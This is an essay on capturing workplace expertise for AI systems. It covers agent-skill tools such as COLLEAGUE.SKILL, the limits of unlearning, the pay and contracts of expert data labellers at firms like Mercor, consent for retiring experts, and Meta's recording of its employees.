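Office work leaves so many traces that the skill behind it can be captured without a camera. In early 2026 Zhou Tianyi, a 24-year-old engineer at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, released COLLEAGUE.SKILL, a free program that turns a colleague's files into an agent skill. The South China Morning Post reported that Zhou told a Chinese news outlet the program was a whim that took less than four hours to build. According to its description, the program was for when "your colleague quit, leaving behind a mountain of unmaintained docs".

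An agent skill is a folder of instructions and examples that an AI agent uses to do a kind of task. According to *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* (2026), the main file begins with a name and a description of at most 1,024 characters. The agent reads only these descriptions when it starts, and opens the full instructions when a task seems to match. The specification recommends keeping the instructions under 500 lines and putting longer material in separate files. That is short for a career's worth of judgement, but the instructions can be written in ordinary prose and the model already has a great deal of knowledge about most jobs, so a skill needs to spell out far less than a 1980s expert system did.

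To use the program described in *COLLEAGUE.SKILL* (Zhou, Liu et al., 2026), the user enters an alias for a colleague and supplies chat logs, emails, documents or screenshots. The program puts the colleague's working methods, standards and rules of thumb in one file, and their manner of speaking and dealing with people in another. An engineer's working file might tell the agent to check code for authentication problems and exposed data before smaller faults. The user can load both files, or only the working methods to leave out the imitation of the colleague's manner.

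The user can also correct the result by objecting, for example, that "he would not say that". The program then records the situation, the wrong response and the right one, and saves the previous version in case the change makes things worse. Zhou and colleagues admit that corrections may build in the bias of whoever makes them. For a retired colleague, that person is likely to be a successor or manager.

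For deployment, Zhou and colleagues recommend explicit participation, limits on what the user collects and how long they keep it, and no compulsory use, but the program can run without the colleague's agreement. By late May 2026, the program's public gallery listed 215 skills from 165 contributors. They treat this as evidence of distribution and don't claim that the skills reproduce a person faithfully or improve anyone's work.

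Other programmers soon wrote tools to resist it. *When Employees Leave, Their AI Clones Carry on Working* (Luo, Tang and Han) describes one that rewrites a worker's documents before a manager collects them. It replaces the valuable parts with "correct but useless nonsense" and keeps the original as a private backup. The tool drew more than four million views in four days, though views are better evidence of interest than of use.

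Luo and colleagues also interviewed a former video editor whom they call Li Yao. Nearly a year after she resigned, former colleagues told her that her old employer's advertisements still used an AI clone of her voice. She was not a retiree. A voice is also easier to recognise than a way of working, so probably no one would have noticed if the company had instead captured how she cut a scene.

### The two layers and the four transformations

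Anyone who works with an AI assistant teaches it by writing prompts and correcting drafts, as Ekelhart, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expertise capture in workplace AI*. Skill can therefore be captured without a special tool or deliberate recording, such as the keystroke recording Meta introduced for its employees. The employer usually controls the system that stores the prompts and corrections. A worker who leaves keeps her skill but loses the assistant she taught, which the employer can go on using.

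Ekelhart and colleagues distinguish two places where an expert's contribution may end up. The context layer is readable material that a model receives when it runs, such as prompts, documents, agent skills, stored memories and logs of past conversations. The parameter layer consists of the numbers inside a trained model, often called its weights. A COLLEAGUE.SKILL package belongs to the context layer, so a person can open it and delete a line. Noritake's design generator holds the archive's style in its parameter layer, which can't be edited line by line.

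They then describe four ways in which a contribution can change:

- **Copying** (they call it "replicative") keeps the original intact but multiplies it, as when software backs up a document or splits it into searchable pieces.
- **Deriving** ("derivative") produces something new from the original, such as a summary or a profile of the worker's preferences.
- **Training into weights** ("parametric") adjusts a model's numbers so that it behaves more like the examples.
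- **Passing on** ("propagative") carries an ability into another system, for instance by training a new model on an old model's answers.

In their main example, an AI assistant drafts an unsuitable reply, and a customer-support worker replaces it with one that applies an approved exception for hardship. The system logs the draft, her version and her name. A quality team reviews the exchange and turns it into an approved example. Software converts the example into an embedding, a list of numbers representing its meaning, so the assistant can find it when a similar case comes up.

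The company also stores the two replies as a preference pair, with hers marked as better. It tunes the model on such pairs and later builds the tuned version into a new assistant. The table applies Ekelhart and colleagues' general ratings to each of these steps.

| Step | Can anyone trace it to her? | Can anyone separate her part? | Can anyone withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log entry (copying) | Yes, if the log keeps her name | Yes, for the copies people know about | Yes, but forgotten copies may survive |
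| Approved example (deriving) | Only if it keeps a link to the log | The example is a separate item, but reviewers' changes and company policy may be mixed in | Yes, if someone also deletes the embedding and any summaries |
| Preference pair (deriving) | Only if it keeps a link to the log | Yes, as one item in a dataset | Yes, but only models trained afterwards will lack it |
| Tuned model (training into weights) | Only roughly, using outside training records | No | Not reliably, unless the company retrains without it |
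| Later assistant (passing on) | Only if records connect every system in the chain | No | Deleting the original may have no effect |

Ekelhart and colleagues treat the quality team's work on the approved example as deriving in their text but as copying in a figure caption. If the reviewers approve her reply word for word, they have copied it, but if they rewrite it to suit other customers, the example is partly theirs.

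The table also shows why the timing of a request matters. A company may promise to delete its logs after ninety days, but Ekelhart and colleagues note that this has little effect on a model tuned on those logs in the second week. A worker who retires after thirty years is likely to make a request long after the model has been tuned. Ekelhart and colleagues propose that systems record each step as it happens, which a later section covers.

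The example is illustrative, and Ekelhart and colleagues did not audit a real company's system, but their account fairly describes common engineering practice. It also doesn't imply that the worker owns everything in the chain. The company had approved the exception, and the customer's details were confidential. Her contribution was recognizing that this customer's case called for the exception. Ekelhart and colleagues accept that employers pay for the systems and have real interests in the result, so they treat separation as useful to both sides.

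### Why can't the company just take her part out?

Separation fails at the tuned model because of how training works. One common method, low-rank adaptation, leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small add-on called an adapter. Part of the original model multiplies its input by a large table of numbers, *W*. The adapter supplies two much smaller tables, *B* and *A*, and the model then uses *W* + *BA* in place of *W*. If *W* has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers, while *B* and *A* at a typical rank of 8 contain 65,536 in total.

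For each preference pair, training adjusts *B* and *A* to reduce the quantity

−log σ(*s*₁ − *s*₂),

where *s*₁ is the model's score for the better reply, *s*₂ is its score for the worse one, and σ converts the difference into a number between 0 and 1. The quantity falls as the gap in favour of the better reply grows. The support worker's pair therefore adjusts the same 65,536 numbers as everyone else's pairs, and the size of the adjustment depends on what the model had already learned from the others. None of the numbers belongs to her. The company can delete the whole adapter, but then it loses every other worker's corrections as well.

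Machine unlearning is the attempt to make a trained model behave as though it had never been trained on certain data. The dependable way is to retrain it without that data, which is expensive and requires the company to have kept the rest. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule et al., 2021) proposed splitting the data into parts and training a separate model on each, so that a deletion affects only one model. The data must be split before training starts, and models that each see only a fraction of it may perform worse.

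Cheaper methods train the finished model further to steer it away from the unwanted material. Two studies from 2024 suggest that this often hides knowledge without removing it. Deeb and Roger, in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, applied such methods to a set of facts and then retrained the model on some of them. On the remaining facts, the model reached 88 percent of its original accuracy, even though those facts could not be guessed from the ones used in retraining.

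In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang and colleagues recovered "forgotten" knowledge just by rounding the model's numbers, which companies routinely do to make a model cheaper to run. For unlearning methods designed to preserve the model's other abilities, the share of that knowledge still present rose from 21 percent to 83 percent. A company could test its model, find the material gone, and then accidentally bring it back by rounding the numbers for use.

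Unlearning methods have had time to improve since then, but Ekelhart and colleagues still don't consider them a realistic way to delete one contributor's work from an ordinary company system. Approximate methods can damage abilities the company wants the system to keep, and it is hard to verify that they worked.

Skill adds a difficulty that these experiments on facts don't capture. Suppose forty support workers corrected the same mistake. A model trained without one worker's correction would probably still offer the hardship exception, because the other thirty-nine taught it to. Even if the company removed her correction perfectly, the assistant might behave the same, so she couldn't tell from its behaviour whether the company had honoured her request. For the same reason, it would be hard to argue that the assistant still depended on her.

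### What resists capture

A video of a welder or a polisher doesn't record touch, such as how hard the hand presses. iSensing Lab, at the University of Aizu in Japan, is developing gloves and shoe insoles that measure pressure, and material from NEDO says they provide information that cameras can't. Some functions, such as recognising which stage of a job the wearer has reached, are still in development. Such a glove could show that an expert pressed more lightly on one part of a casting, but not what she felt there that made her do so.

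Context is harder to measure. Daikin's fifteen-point drop between the training centre and real sites came from ordinary conditions such as lighting. In office work, a company often has to remove the context that makes a lesson useful before sharing it. For example, a note might record that one farm pays late every spring and always catches up after the harvest. Removing the details that identify the farm leaves only the advice that some customers pay late. Ekelhart and colleagues call it an open question whether software can reliably separate a lesson from the case it came from.

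Experts also know when a rule has stopped applying. The baker in the previous section could add a condition about cold trays because someone showed her a case the program got wrong. A later assistant may keep offering the hardship exception after the company changes its policy, and by then the worker who understood why the exception existed may have retired.

In *mimeo*, Kassis (2026) tried to measure whether a text file can preserve this sort of judgement. The program of the same name compiles an agent skill from a person's published work. Kassis built files for four well-known experts, including the AI researchers Richard Sutton and Andrej Karpathy. He compared an agent using these files with the same agent given no file, a one-line instruction to act as the expert, or a profile that a model had written from memory. For some tests he added an agent that could search the same published sources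 by keyword.

The files were good for looking things up. On 20 questions about obscure remarks, the agent with a mimeo file answered all of them, the agent with keyword search answered 15 to 17, and the agents without sources answered at most 10. Kassis had written the questions from the same material as the files, so the perfect score isn't surprising, and the sample was too small to show that the file was better than the search. Agents using profiles written from memory attributed the wrong position to the expert on 3 or 4 of the 20 questions, which the agent with no file never did.

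The tests of judgement were too easy to show whether an expert's file helped. In engineering tasks, the agent found 94 to 97 percent of the planted problems with or without the file. In 16 new situations that called for the expert's principles, every version scored between 94 and 100 percent. In another test, the agent could choose whether to open the file, and it did so in only 5 of 16 runs.

Kassis also asked four AI models to judge which answers sounded more like the expert. Two of them preferred the answers based on a model's stereotype of that expert, and the other two found no difference. An employer who checks a retired engineer's agent skill by asking whether it sounds like her could easily approve one based on a stereotype of her.

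These were public figures with large published records, whereas a retiring technician may have published nothing. The Japanese projects are closer to her situation, but their strongest results are forecasts or the companies' own tests. A large customer-support study, covered later, provides better evidence that captured skill helps other people, though its workers were not retirees.

Kassis suggests that a company that has interviewed or shadowed an expert set aside some later cases and compare the agent's choices with the expert's, including which cues each noticed and when each stopped looking. For a retiring expert, the company could keep the cases from her last few months out of the record. It would have to arrange this before she left, and it should include cases where the usual rule gave the wrong answer.

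## What do specialists hired to train AI do, sign and earn?

AI developers already buy cases like these, though mostly from people who are still working. This trade in examples and grades is usually called expert data labelling, and a single task can now pay a lawyer about $2,000.

### One task from start to finish

Mercor, a San Francisco company that finds specialists for AI developers, has recruited intellectual-property lawyers for Project Atlas. According to its job advertisement, *IP Law Expert*, each lawyer first recreates the folders she uses every day, including client memos, trademark drafts, search results, licensing agreements and email threads. She then writes tasks that require an AI agent to work through several of those files.

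Suppose she invents a drinks company that wants to launch a bottled iced tea in three weeks and asks whether the name is safe. The trademark search looks clear. But an email from six years earlier mentions a settlement in which the company promised a rival never to use that name on bottled drinks. The lawyer writes a model answer, which advises against the launch and gives the reason. She also writes a scoring guide, or rubric:

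- 4 points for finding the settlement
- 3 points for seeing that it covers iced tea
- 2 points for warning that three weeks is too short to renegotiate
- 1 point for proposing a sensible next step

Other lawyers on the project check the task for realism before it goes to the developer. To use it as a test, the developer keeps it out of the training data and counts how many of the 10 points its model earns. To use it for training instead, the developer has the model attempt the task many times, while a second model marks each attempt against the rubric. If four attempts score 9, 4, 4 and 3, the average is 5. A common training method then makes the steps behind the first attempt more likely, because it beat the average by 4 points, and the steps behind the other three less likely. The lawyer doesn't need to see any of these attempts, and the developer can run thousands more without paying her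 again.

The lawyer can write a model answer without explaining how she does it, just as Polanyi's cyclist can ride without explaining how. But to write the rubric, she has to put into words what makes an answer good, much as a 1980s expert had to state rules. If she would also have distrusted the clean search result for a reason she can't name, the rubric has no points for that. Unlike a 1980s expert system, though, the AI model doesn't follow her rules. Training rewards any route to a high score, so the rubric captures her standards better than her methods.

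Most tasks are less elaborate. ifeng's Chinese-language feature *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026; the title means roughly "Their new job is teaching AI to replace them") follows Katya (a pseudonym), a former content marketer who had lost her work to ChatGPT. On her first Mercor project, several hundred people wrote questions that a chatbot user might ask, then ideal answers, then detailed criteria for judging an answer. Each task took hours. Katya liked the work. Managers referred only to "the client", and nobody told her whose model she was training or what the project was for.

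Handshake, a careers network for students and graduates that now also supplies AI developers, has its specialists write prompts, compare a model's responses and correct them with academic citations. Its *Original Work and Prohibition on Usage of LLMs Policy* bars them from using a language model for this work and requires them to keep their notes and drafts for at least 90 days and hand over copies on request. If Handshake concludes that someone used a language model, it pays nothing for the work, including hours already spent. The rule makes sense because developers are paying for human judgement, but the drafts may show more of a specialist's reasoning than the finished answer does.

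### Who does the hiring?

Mercor began in 2023 as a recruitment site for overseas engineers, then switched to supplying professionals who could produce data because AI developers kept asking for them. About 30,000 professionals now work through it each week, according to ifeng. Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as clients and puts Mercor's valuation at $10 billion. Scale AI and Surge AI grew earlier, hiring thousands of people to write and grade chatbot replies. All three companies compete with Turing, which started by placing remote programmers, and micro1, which screens applicants with an AI interviewer.

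None of these companies appears to recruit retirees as a group. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists the workers as professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, full-time workers with a side job and recent graduates with advanced degrees. In its advertisement for lawyers, Mercor requires an active licence and day-to-day use of the standard legal databases, and it wants tasks based on matters the lawyer handles "today". A lawyer who retired last spring and kept her licence might still qualify, but even a very good one who retired five years ago probably wouldn't.

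A retiree who was hired would presumably receive the standard terms, since Mercor tells contractors it cannot remove or amend individual sections of its agreements. The evidence below on pay and contracts comes from younger contractors and the companies' own documents.

### Pay, hours and job security

The highest recent rate is $400 an hour. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reported in October that recruiters were offering it to civil rights attorneys. Other offers are much lower. Mercor's *Intellectual Property Lawyer* is an hourly version of the Project Atlas job, AITraining.jobs' *Geophysics Expert* is for work on mineral exploration, and the job board aitrainer.work lists a legal job at micro1.

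| Work | Advertised pay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Civil rights attorney | $400 an hour | PYMNTS |
| Intellectual-property lawyer, by the hour | $100–120 an hour | Mercor |
| Intellectual-property lawyer, by the task | about $1,750–2,150 a task | Mercor |
| Mineral exploration geophysicist | $80–90 an hour | AITraining.jobs |
| Copywriter | from $45 an hour | ifeng |
| Legal reviewer of AI-written interview material | $27.50 an hour | aitrainer.work |

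The highest hourly rate offered to lawyers in the table is almost fifteen times the lowest. Some of that gap reflects the difference between building a hard problem and checking someone else's interview questions. The offers were also made at different times, and they don't show what people actually took home.

Payment by the task makes the lawyer bear the risk that a task takes longer than expected. To match the pay rate of the hourly version of the same job, she would have to finish each task in 15 to 22 hours, including any revisions after review. Mercor may invite those who perform best on per-task pay to switch to hourly pay, which is safer for them.

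Specialists' earnings depend at least as much on hours as on rates. Handshake describes a typical week as 5 to 20 hours, on projects lasting from two weeks to more than three months. Mercor's revenue gives a rough idea of average pay. Contrary Research, part of an investment firm, put that revenue at $450 million a year in October 2025. Spread over 30,000 people a week, that is about $290 each, or less than four hours at the geophysicist's rate, even if Mercor kept nothing. Revenue may well have grown since, but even if it had doubled, the average would still be under $600. Presumably a few specialists earn a great deal and many earn very little.

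The work can also stop without notice. Katya had been saving for the deposit on a flat when her first project paused, two days after she started. A few days later, a supervisor announced that it was over. Mercor's next offer reached her on a Sunday evening. The induction call was 45 minutes after she signed, and she worked that night until she had to sleep. In *Legal Expert (J.D./LL.B.)*, Mercor invites lawyers to join a pool that stays open whether or not the company has a project for them.

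Contractors on Musen, a larger Mercor project, made a similar complaint, according to VnExpress' *World's youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts*. One moved to a successor project, Nova, and found nearly identical tasks at $5 less an hour. Mercor's head of communications called the contractors' claims inaccurate, and its chief executive, Brendan Foody, said the company had made clear that Musen was temporary. Foody's account and the contractors' could both be true, since Mercor could have warned them that Musen was temporary and then offered nearly the same work for less.

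A retired engineer with a pension could cope with a cancelled project more easily than Katya and could also turn down the $5 cut, which gives the engineer some bargaining power that the typical contractor lacks.

### What do they sign?

micro1's *Understanding your expert agreement* summarises the company's contract. The specialist is an independent contractor, responsible for her own taxes, insurance and equipment. Everything she makes in connection with the work belongs to micro1. She assigns it irrevocably and worldwide, and waives her moral rights, which in many countries include the right to have her name on her work. She must keep the client's identity secret, along with the existence of the agreement itself, and these duties continue after she leaves. Either side can end the contract on five business days' notice. Disputes go to private arbitration, without a jury and without class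 actions.

The trademark lawyer who assigns a rubric keeps the skill behind it and can go on advising drinks companies. But some contracts may cover more than the rubric. RBUS's *Read Before You Sign*, an anonymous guide for AI contractors, warns of clauses that claim inventions "hereafter conceived" on any subject the work may touch. It suggests attaching a list of earlier work that stays with the contractor. The guide doesn't link these clauses to named companies, so it is weak evidence of how common they are. Its advice is also hard to follow at a company that won't change its forms.

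RBUS also argues that the companies make most of their money from what applicants hand over while signing up. That seems wrong for Mercor, whose revenue comes mainly from expert-made data, according to Contrary Research. Applicants do give something away, though. Under its terms, micro1 owns the interview, its content and its results, and may use the results to improve its own products, although it limits its use of any work an applicant produces during the interview. An applicant who explains how she diagnoses a failing pump leaves a recording behind even if she never hears back. The micro1 contract also has a clause on biometric data, but the company tells contractors that most projects don't record their voice or face.

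Mercor lets people read every agreement before signing, and signing the offer letter doesn't bind them to the rest. In that respect, its process is better than a form that people accept by clicking. Mercor's *Social Media and Internet Use Policies* let contractors list the job on LinkedIn as contract work, with a general description. They may not name the client, post examples of the work, or reuse elsewhere anything they made for Mercor or its clients.

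The restriction on reuse binds only the author. A company that owns a rubric outright can supply it to a second developer without owing the author anything more, unless its deal with the first developer forbids that. Some restrictions have also covered the author's next job. Under an older version of Mercor's *Terms of service*, workers could not work for any client the company had introduced them to for two years after leaving, unless Mercor agreed.

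These terms poorly suit a retiring expert who wants to leave something with her name on it, as Deloitte supposes many do. Some specialists are open about the work, however. In a public notice titled *Handshake AI Fellowship*, the Rutgers AI Ethics Lab says that Handshake, an intermediary, paid one of the lab's academics, Nathan C. Walker, to evaluate model outputs, and that the university's conflict-of-interest office had reviewed the arrangement. The notice does not name a developer.

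Contractor status is the norm across the trade. Mercor offers only contract work and will not convert a contract into a job. In 2024 and 2025, workers filed proposed class actions in California accusing Scale AI and Surge AI of misclassifying them as contractors, a legal question covered in a later section. Contractors don't get health insurance through the work, which matters less to an American over 65, who already has Medicare, than to a 30-year-old copywriter.

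### The Mercor data breach

Specialists hand over a good deal of personal information to get work. In or around March 2026, hackers took several terabytes of data from Mercor, reportedly through a flaw in LiteLLM, which is open-source software. Hausfeld, a law firm suing the company, says in *Mercor Data Breach* that the data may include sensitive personal and professional information about candidates as well as contractors. SC Media reports in *Mercor subjected to several breach-related lawsuits* that Meta paused its work with Mercor, which was reportedly one of thousands of companies affected.

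The first suits against Mercor were filed on 1 April. One, summarised in ClaimDepot's *Mercor class action alleges AI startup failed to protect data*, alleges that the breach exposed the data of more than 40,000 people. By 22 April, Katherine Bindley (2026) of the *Wall Street Journal* had counted at least seven class actions, and no court had yet found Mercor liable. If a similar breach happened at micro1, contractors suing as a group would have to overcome their class-action waiver before a judge considered the breach itself.

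### Documents from earlier jobs

Writing new problems is slow, and experienced people often still have old ones. Mercor had offered to pay professionals for material from previous jobs, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed in Gizmodo's *AI Training Data Giant Mercor Is Reportedly Looking to Buy the Work*. For example, it asked visual effects artists for production scenes with camera and motion data. Much of that material probably belongs to the studios. Mercor told the *Journal* that it "does not buy intellectual property", but its messages included the words "looking to purchase".

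The statement could be literally true if Mercor pays for a copy and permission to use it, without acquiring ownership. Even then, an artist who doesn't own a scene can't give permission to use it.

In *Finance Document Licensing*, Mercor offered $1 for a sample Word document, with a larger licensing deal to follow if the quality was good enough. It wanted real investment memos, equity research, credit memos, audit reports and board updates. The terms excluded anything written with AI, owned by a current or former employer, covered by a duty of confidentiality, or under someone else's copyright.

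Very few real documents can meet both sets of conditions. Bank employees write most credit memos, and the bank usually owns them. A retired consultant who ran her own practice may own her reports, depending on her contracts, but the figures in them came from clients who expected her to keep them confidential. The safest supplier is someone who wrote an investment memo about her own money. If Mercor collected a large library of such documents, it either found many careful freelancers or accepted documents from some people who hadn't read the conditions closely.

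Retirees are especially at risk here. An engineer who kept thirty years of fault reports in her garage may sincerely believe they are hers because she wrote them, and the colleague who could have corrected her has retired too. Her former employer can license its own copies to an AI developer and may owe her nothing. A later section covers ownership.

Project Atlas avoids using old files by having lawyers rebuild their folders, and Mercor promises that the work involves no confidential information from any employer or client. This protects confidentiality if the lawyer invents everything, as in the iced tea example. But Mercor also wants tasks grounded in matters she handles, and the details that make a case hard are often the ones that would identify it. If only one drinks company ever signed a settlement like the one in that example, changing its name would hide very little. Removing the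 identifying details can make the task less instructive, just as removing the farm from the note about late payment removed most of the lesson.

If a specialist does submit something confidential or owned by someone else, the specialist tends to bear the risk. For example, Handshake's *Terms of Service* (2025), which cover its AI interviewer but not its paid projects, require users to affirm that what they submit is not confidential, guarantee that they are its sole owner, and agree to cover Handshake's costs if someone else claims it. The terms also limit Handshake's liability to users to $100. Someone who answers an interview question with a story about a former client has therefore affirmed that the story is not confidential and guaranteed that they alone own it, probably without noticing.

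Former employers do sue over files. In September 2025, Scale AI sued its rival Mercor and Eugene Ling, one of Scale's own former managers. According to Bloomberg Government's *Scale AI Sues Rival Startup Mercor, Alleging Secrets Theft* (2025), Scale alleged that Ling had copied more than 100 customer strategy and other internal documents to a personal drive while in contact with Mercor. Those were sales documents, not a specialist's working files, but the case shows that a company may sue the individual as well as the rival. An employer whose reports had already been absorbed into a model's parameters would have even more reason to pursue the person who supplied them, because it could not reliably remove them.

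### The Codifier's Curse

Why would specialists sell their judgement to companies that hope to automate it? Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, call the problem the Codifier's Curse. Experts earn a premium for handling cases that machines can't. Each time an expert resolves one and somebody records the answer, the case becomes training data and the premium shrinks a little. Their model describes the growth of everything that machines can draw on as

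growth = δ(*A* + *K*)(*T*ₙ + *T*ₘ) + β*T*ₙ.

The first part is ordinary research, which builds on public knowledge (*A*) and on companies' private data (*K*) at a rate δ. *T*ₙ is the hours of research on things that nobody can yet measure, and *T*ₘ is the hours on things that somebody can. The second part, the curse, multiplies the hours experts spend exercising judgement by β, the share of that judgement that digital systems record. β is close to zero for a nurse whose ward keeps poor notes. It is about as high as it can be for the trademark lawyer, whose whole job when writing a rubric is to record that judgement.

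Catalini and colleagues compare the experts' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's best choice leaves everyone worse off when all make it. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a field has 200 specialists. Each can earn $20,000 by training a model, but doing so lowers every specialist's future earnings, including their own, by $300. A specialist who trains a model therefore gains $19,700, whatever the others do. If all 200 do it, each earns $20,000 but loses $60,000. They would all be better off if nobody did it, but a specialist who refuses alone loses $59,700 and is paid nothing.

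Now suppose one of the 200 is about to retire. She has no future earnings in the field to lose, so she keeps the whole $20,000 while the other 199 bear the lost earnings. She faces no dilemma and is likely to sell first, which makes any agreement among the others to hold back much harder to keep. If her skill is unique, as Al Gilbreath's nearly was at Schlumberger, no rival can undercut her, and she can hold out for a price that reflects what the skill is worth to the buyer. Catalini and colleagues think this is rare.

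I find the dilemma more convincing than the equation. In the equation, an hour of judgement adds the same amount whether it comes from a novice or a veteran, and whether it produces the first rubric about trademark settlements or the four-hundredth. Real data surely has diminishing returns, so the curse should take effect quickly at first and then slow as contributions to a field accumulate. Catalini and colleagues also argue that checking machines' work will become the scarce and valuable part of the economy. If so, the experts who train a model may raise demand for people like themselves, at least for a time.

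Pay data can't yet settle the matter. Lawyers earning $400 an hour could be earning what they can before their skill loses value, or they could be scarce. The $5-an-hour drop between Musen and Nova is what the curse predicts, but an employer with thousands of available workers might cut pay anyway. A proper test would track the rate for one kind of task in one specialty through several generations of models and compare it with what the same people charge their ordinary clients.

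### Is demand for specialists rising or falling?

Demand for specialists has so far risen as models learn more from tasks with checkable answers, according to ifeng. Models trained on people's ratings had become good at sounding clever without being reliable. Coding was the exception, because a program can be checked by running it, which lets a model practise by trial and error without an expert marking each attempt. Developers wanted the same success in fields where answers can't be checked automatically, so they spent billions of dollars on professionals who could write the tests, such as the lawyer's rubric, which is meant to make trademark advice checkable.

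The companies that sell this labour expect to sell more of it. In a job advertisement, Handshake forecast that spending on training data would grow three to five times over the next few years. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* counts a task as properly covered if public AI tests include at least five questions on it. By that measure, 208 of 923 occupations have at least one covered task, including 5 of 7 in law but only 12 of 89 among healthcare practitioners. Of 18,797 individual tasks, 924 are covered.

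The map includes only public tests that models haven't yet mastered. Some of its blank areas are surely work still to do, which is how Mercor would like readers to see them. But a developer may already have thousands of private nursing tasks, and an occupation whose tests had all become too easy would look the same as one that nobody had tested. Other areas may stay blank because no developer expects to make money there.

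The changing content of the work is better evidence. A few years ago, labellers wrote chatbot replies and picked the better of two answers. Tasks like Katya's came next, with a rubric that took hours, and now Mercor pays around $2,000 for a single problem that is set inside a lawyer's whole working environment. Developers would not pay for that if cheaper tasks still taught their models enough. So the curse seems real for particular tasks, which lose their value as models master them, but total demand has kept growing because harder tasks have replaced them.

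Each rubric covers one problem, so each new problem currently needs another expert. If a model learned to write good rubrics from the thousands it had seen, training would need far fewer experts. Demand would then remain only for specialists who could spot a bad rubric or who knew about cases that had never appeared in anyone's files. Many retiring experts fit that description, but unless they keep practising, their knowledge of current work will be out of date within a few years, and adverts already ask for people who still do the work.

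## When is an expert's consent valid?

The trademark lawyer who writes rubrics for Mercor knows that she is making training material, and she could have turned the work down. A Daikin engineer with a camera around his neck, or a support worker whose corrections go into a log, may know much less about what the company will do with the record and may have no way to say no. All of them might have signed something. Whether a signature amounts to valid consent depends on four tests:

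- The expert knows what the company intends to do with the record.
- The expert can refuse without penalty.
- The expert agrees to specific purposes, so a new purpose needs a new agreement.
- The expert can withdraw.

The tests for valid consent follow European data-protection law fairly closely. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and lets people withdraw it at any time. Researchers must meet similar tests before they enrol a patient in a drug trial. Ordinary contract law is less strict, and usually binds people to a document even if they only skimmed it and signed because they needed the money.

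### Four engineers at a water company

Suppose a water company wants an AI assistant that can diagnose failing pumps, and plans to record engineers as they talk through faults. One engineer is a 45-year-old employee. Another is a contractor whom the company would hire to make the recordings. A third retires in six weeks, and a fourth retired two years ago. They would probably fare like this:

| Engineer | Knows the uses | Can refuse without penalty | Agrees to specific purposes | Can withdraw |
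|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | Only those the company has described, but she can keep asking | Doubtful, since her manager decides her pay | Often not, if a general staff policy covers the recordings | In theory, though it may be awkward at work |
| Contractor | Knows the work is for AI, perhaps not for which product | Yes, but she loses the job | Rarely, if she assigns all rights | Can stop work, but can't recall what she has delivered |
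| Retires in six weeks | Only those the company plans before she leaves | Mostly, unless she hopes for consulting work | Yes, if somebody writes them down in time | Only if she hears about later uses |
| Retired two years ago | Only if the company contacts him | Yes for a new interview, no for recordings the company already holds | Yes for a new interview, but the company may never ask about old ones | Only if he knows what the company has kept |

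Even an honest company can fail the first test, because it may not know yet how it will use the recordings. It might plan a tool for its own staff and later get an offer for the recordings, as the hospital did for the nurse's cases. It can still tell the engineer which people will use the assistant at first, whether it might sell the recordings, and whether it will only store her words in a file or also use them to train a model.

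Refusing is hardest for an employee. If seven out of eight engineers have agreed and redundancies are coming, she can work out that saying no might put her job at risk, even if nobody threatens her. A contractor hired to make recordings loses the whole job if she refuses, but nobody would expect a company to pay for recordings she won't make. It would be different if the company had hired her to mend pumps and then slipped the recordings into her contract renewal.

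An engineer with only six weeks of wages left to lose is freer to refuse than anyone else on the payroll. The company has no hold over an engineer who has already retired, so his consent to a new interview would be about as free as consent can be. But he is also the expert the company is least likely to ask, because it may not need him. It already has his fault reports, his emails and perhaps a film of him at work, and he had no reason to set conditions on any of them when they were made.

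A consent form that covers "training and knowledge sharing" could be read as permitting either a video for apprentices or a product sold to every water company in the country. A better form would permit an AI assistant for the company's own maintenance staff, rule out selling the recordings, and require the company to ask the expert again before any other use. If she is about to retire, the form should also record how to reach her after she leaves, because her work email address will stop working.

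Withdrawing consent works for a recording or a text file, but mostly fails once a company has trained a model on it. An engineer therefore needs to know before she signs when training will start. The company could also promise not to train on her recordings until ninety days after her last shift, so that she could reconsider when she no longer had a manager there.

### Meta's recording of its employees

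On 21 April 2026 a research scientist at Meta announced the Model Capability Initiative in a memo to colleagues. The company was installing software on its US employees' computers to capture mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional screenshots. According to Khaleej Times' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026), the company's reason was that its models struggled with things people do easily, such as choosing from a dropdown menu. Staff could help "simply by doing their daily work". A spokesman promised that Meta would use the data only to train models, never to assess performance.

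Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, gave a further reason at a company meeting. WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program* quotes leaked audio in which he said that "AI models learn from watching really smart people do things". He added that Meta's staff were on average significantly more intelligent than the contractors it could hire to produce such data, implying that the recordings were valuable because of who made them.

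Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* reports that when employees asked how to opt out, Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, replied, "No there is no opt out on your work provided laptop." He suggested that employees worried about the tool monitoring Gmail not check personal email at work. In the same week, Meta confirmed that it would lay off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce. Bosworth had already told staff that the company was building towards agents that "primarily do the work" while people direct and review them.

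In *Petition Against Meta's Model Capability Initiative*, staff warned that the software would inevitably collect health information and social security numbers, and alleged that only executives could opt out. They also complained that nobody had shown them a completed privacy review, though Bosworth had said there was one. Futurism quotes the petition's objection to companies "nonconsensually extracting" employees' data for AI training. In May, flyers calling Meta an "Employee Data Extraction Factory" appeared in several US offices, while staff in Britain were trying to unionise (The Next Web, *Meta employees protest new mouse-tracking software days before mass layoffs*, 2026).

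The recording was also broader than Meta had first described. Allwork.Space's *Meta’s AI Click-Tracking Tool Collects More Employee Data Than Initially Disclosed* (2026), a Reuters report, said the tool covered more than 200 apps and websites. It also captured emails and messages that colleagues abroad sent to anyone in the United States. One employee studied the log files and concluded in a post that Meta could use them to build "a complete behavioral model of how a knowledge worker does their job". Meta called her conclusions "fundamentally inaccurate" but declined to address questions about the post's claims. If she was right, the data captured far more of employees' skill than how they use dropdown menus.

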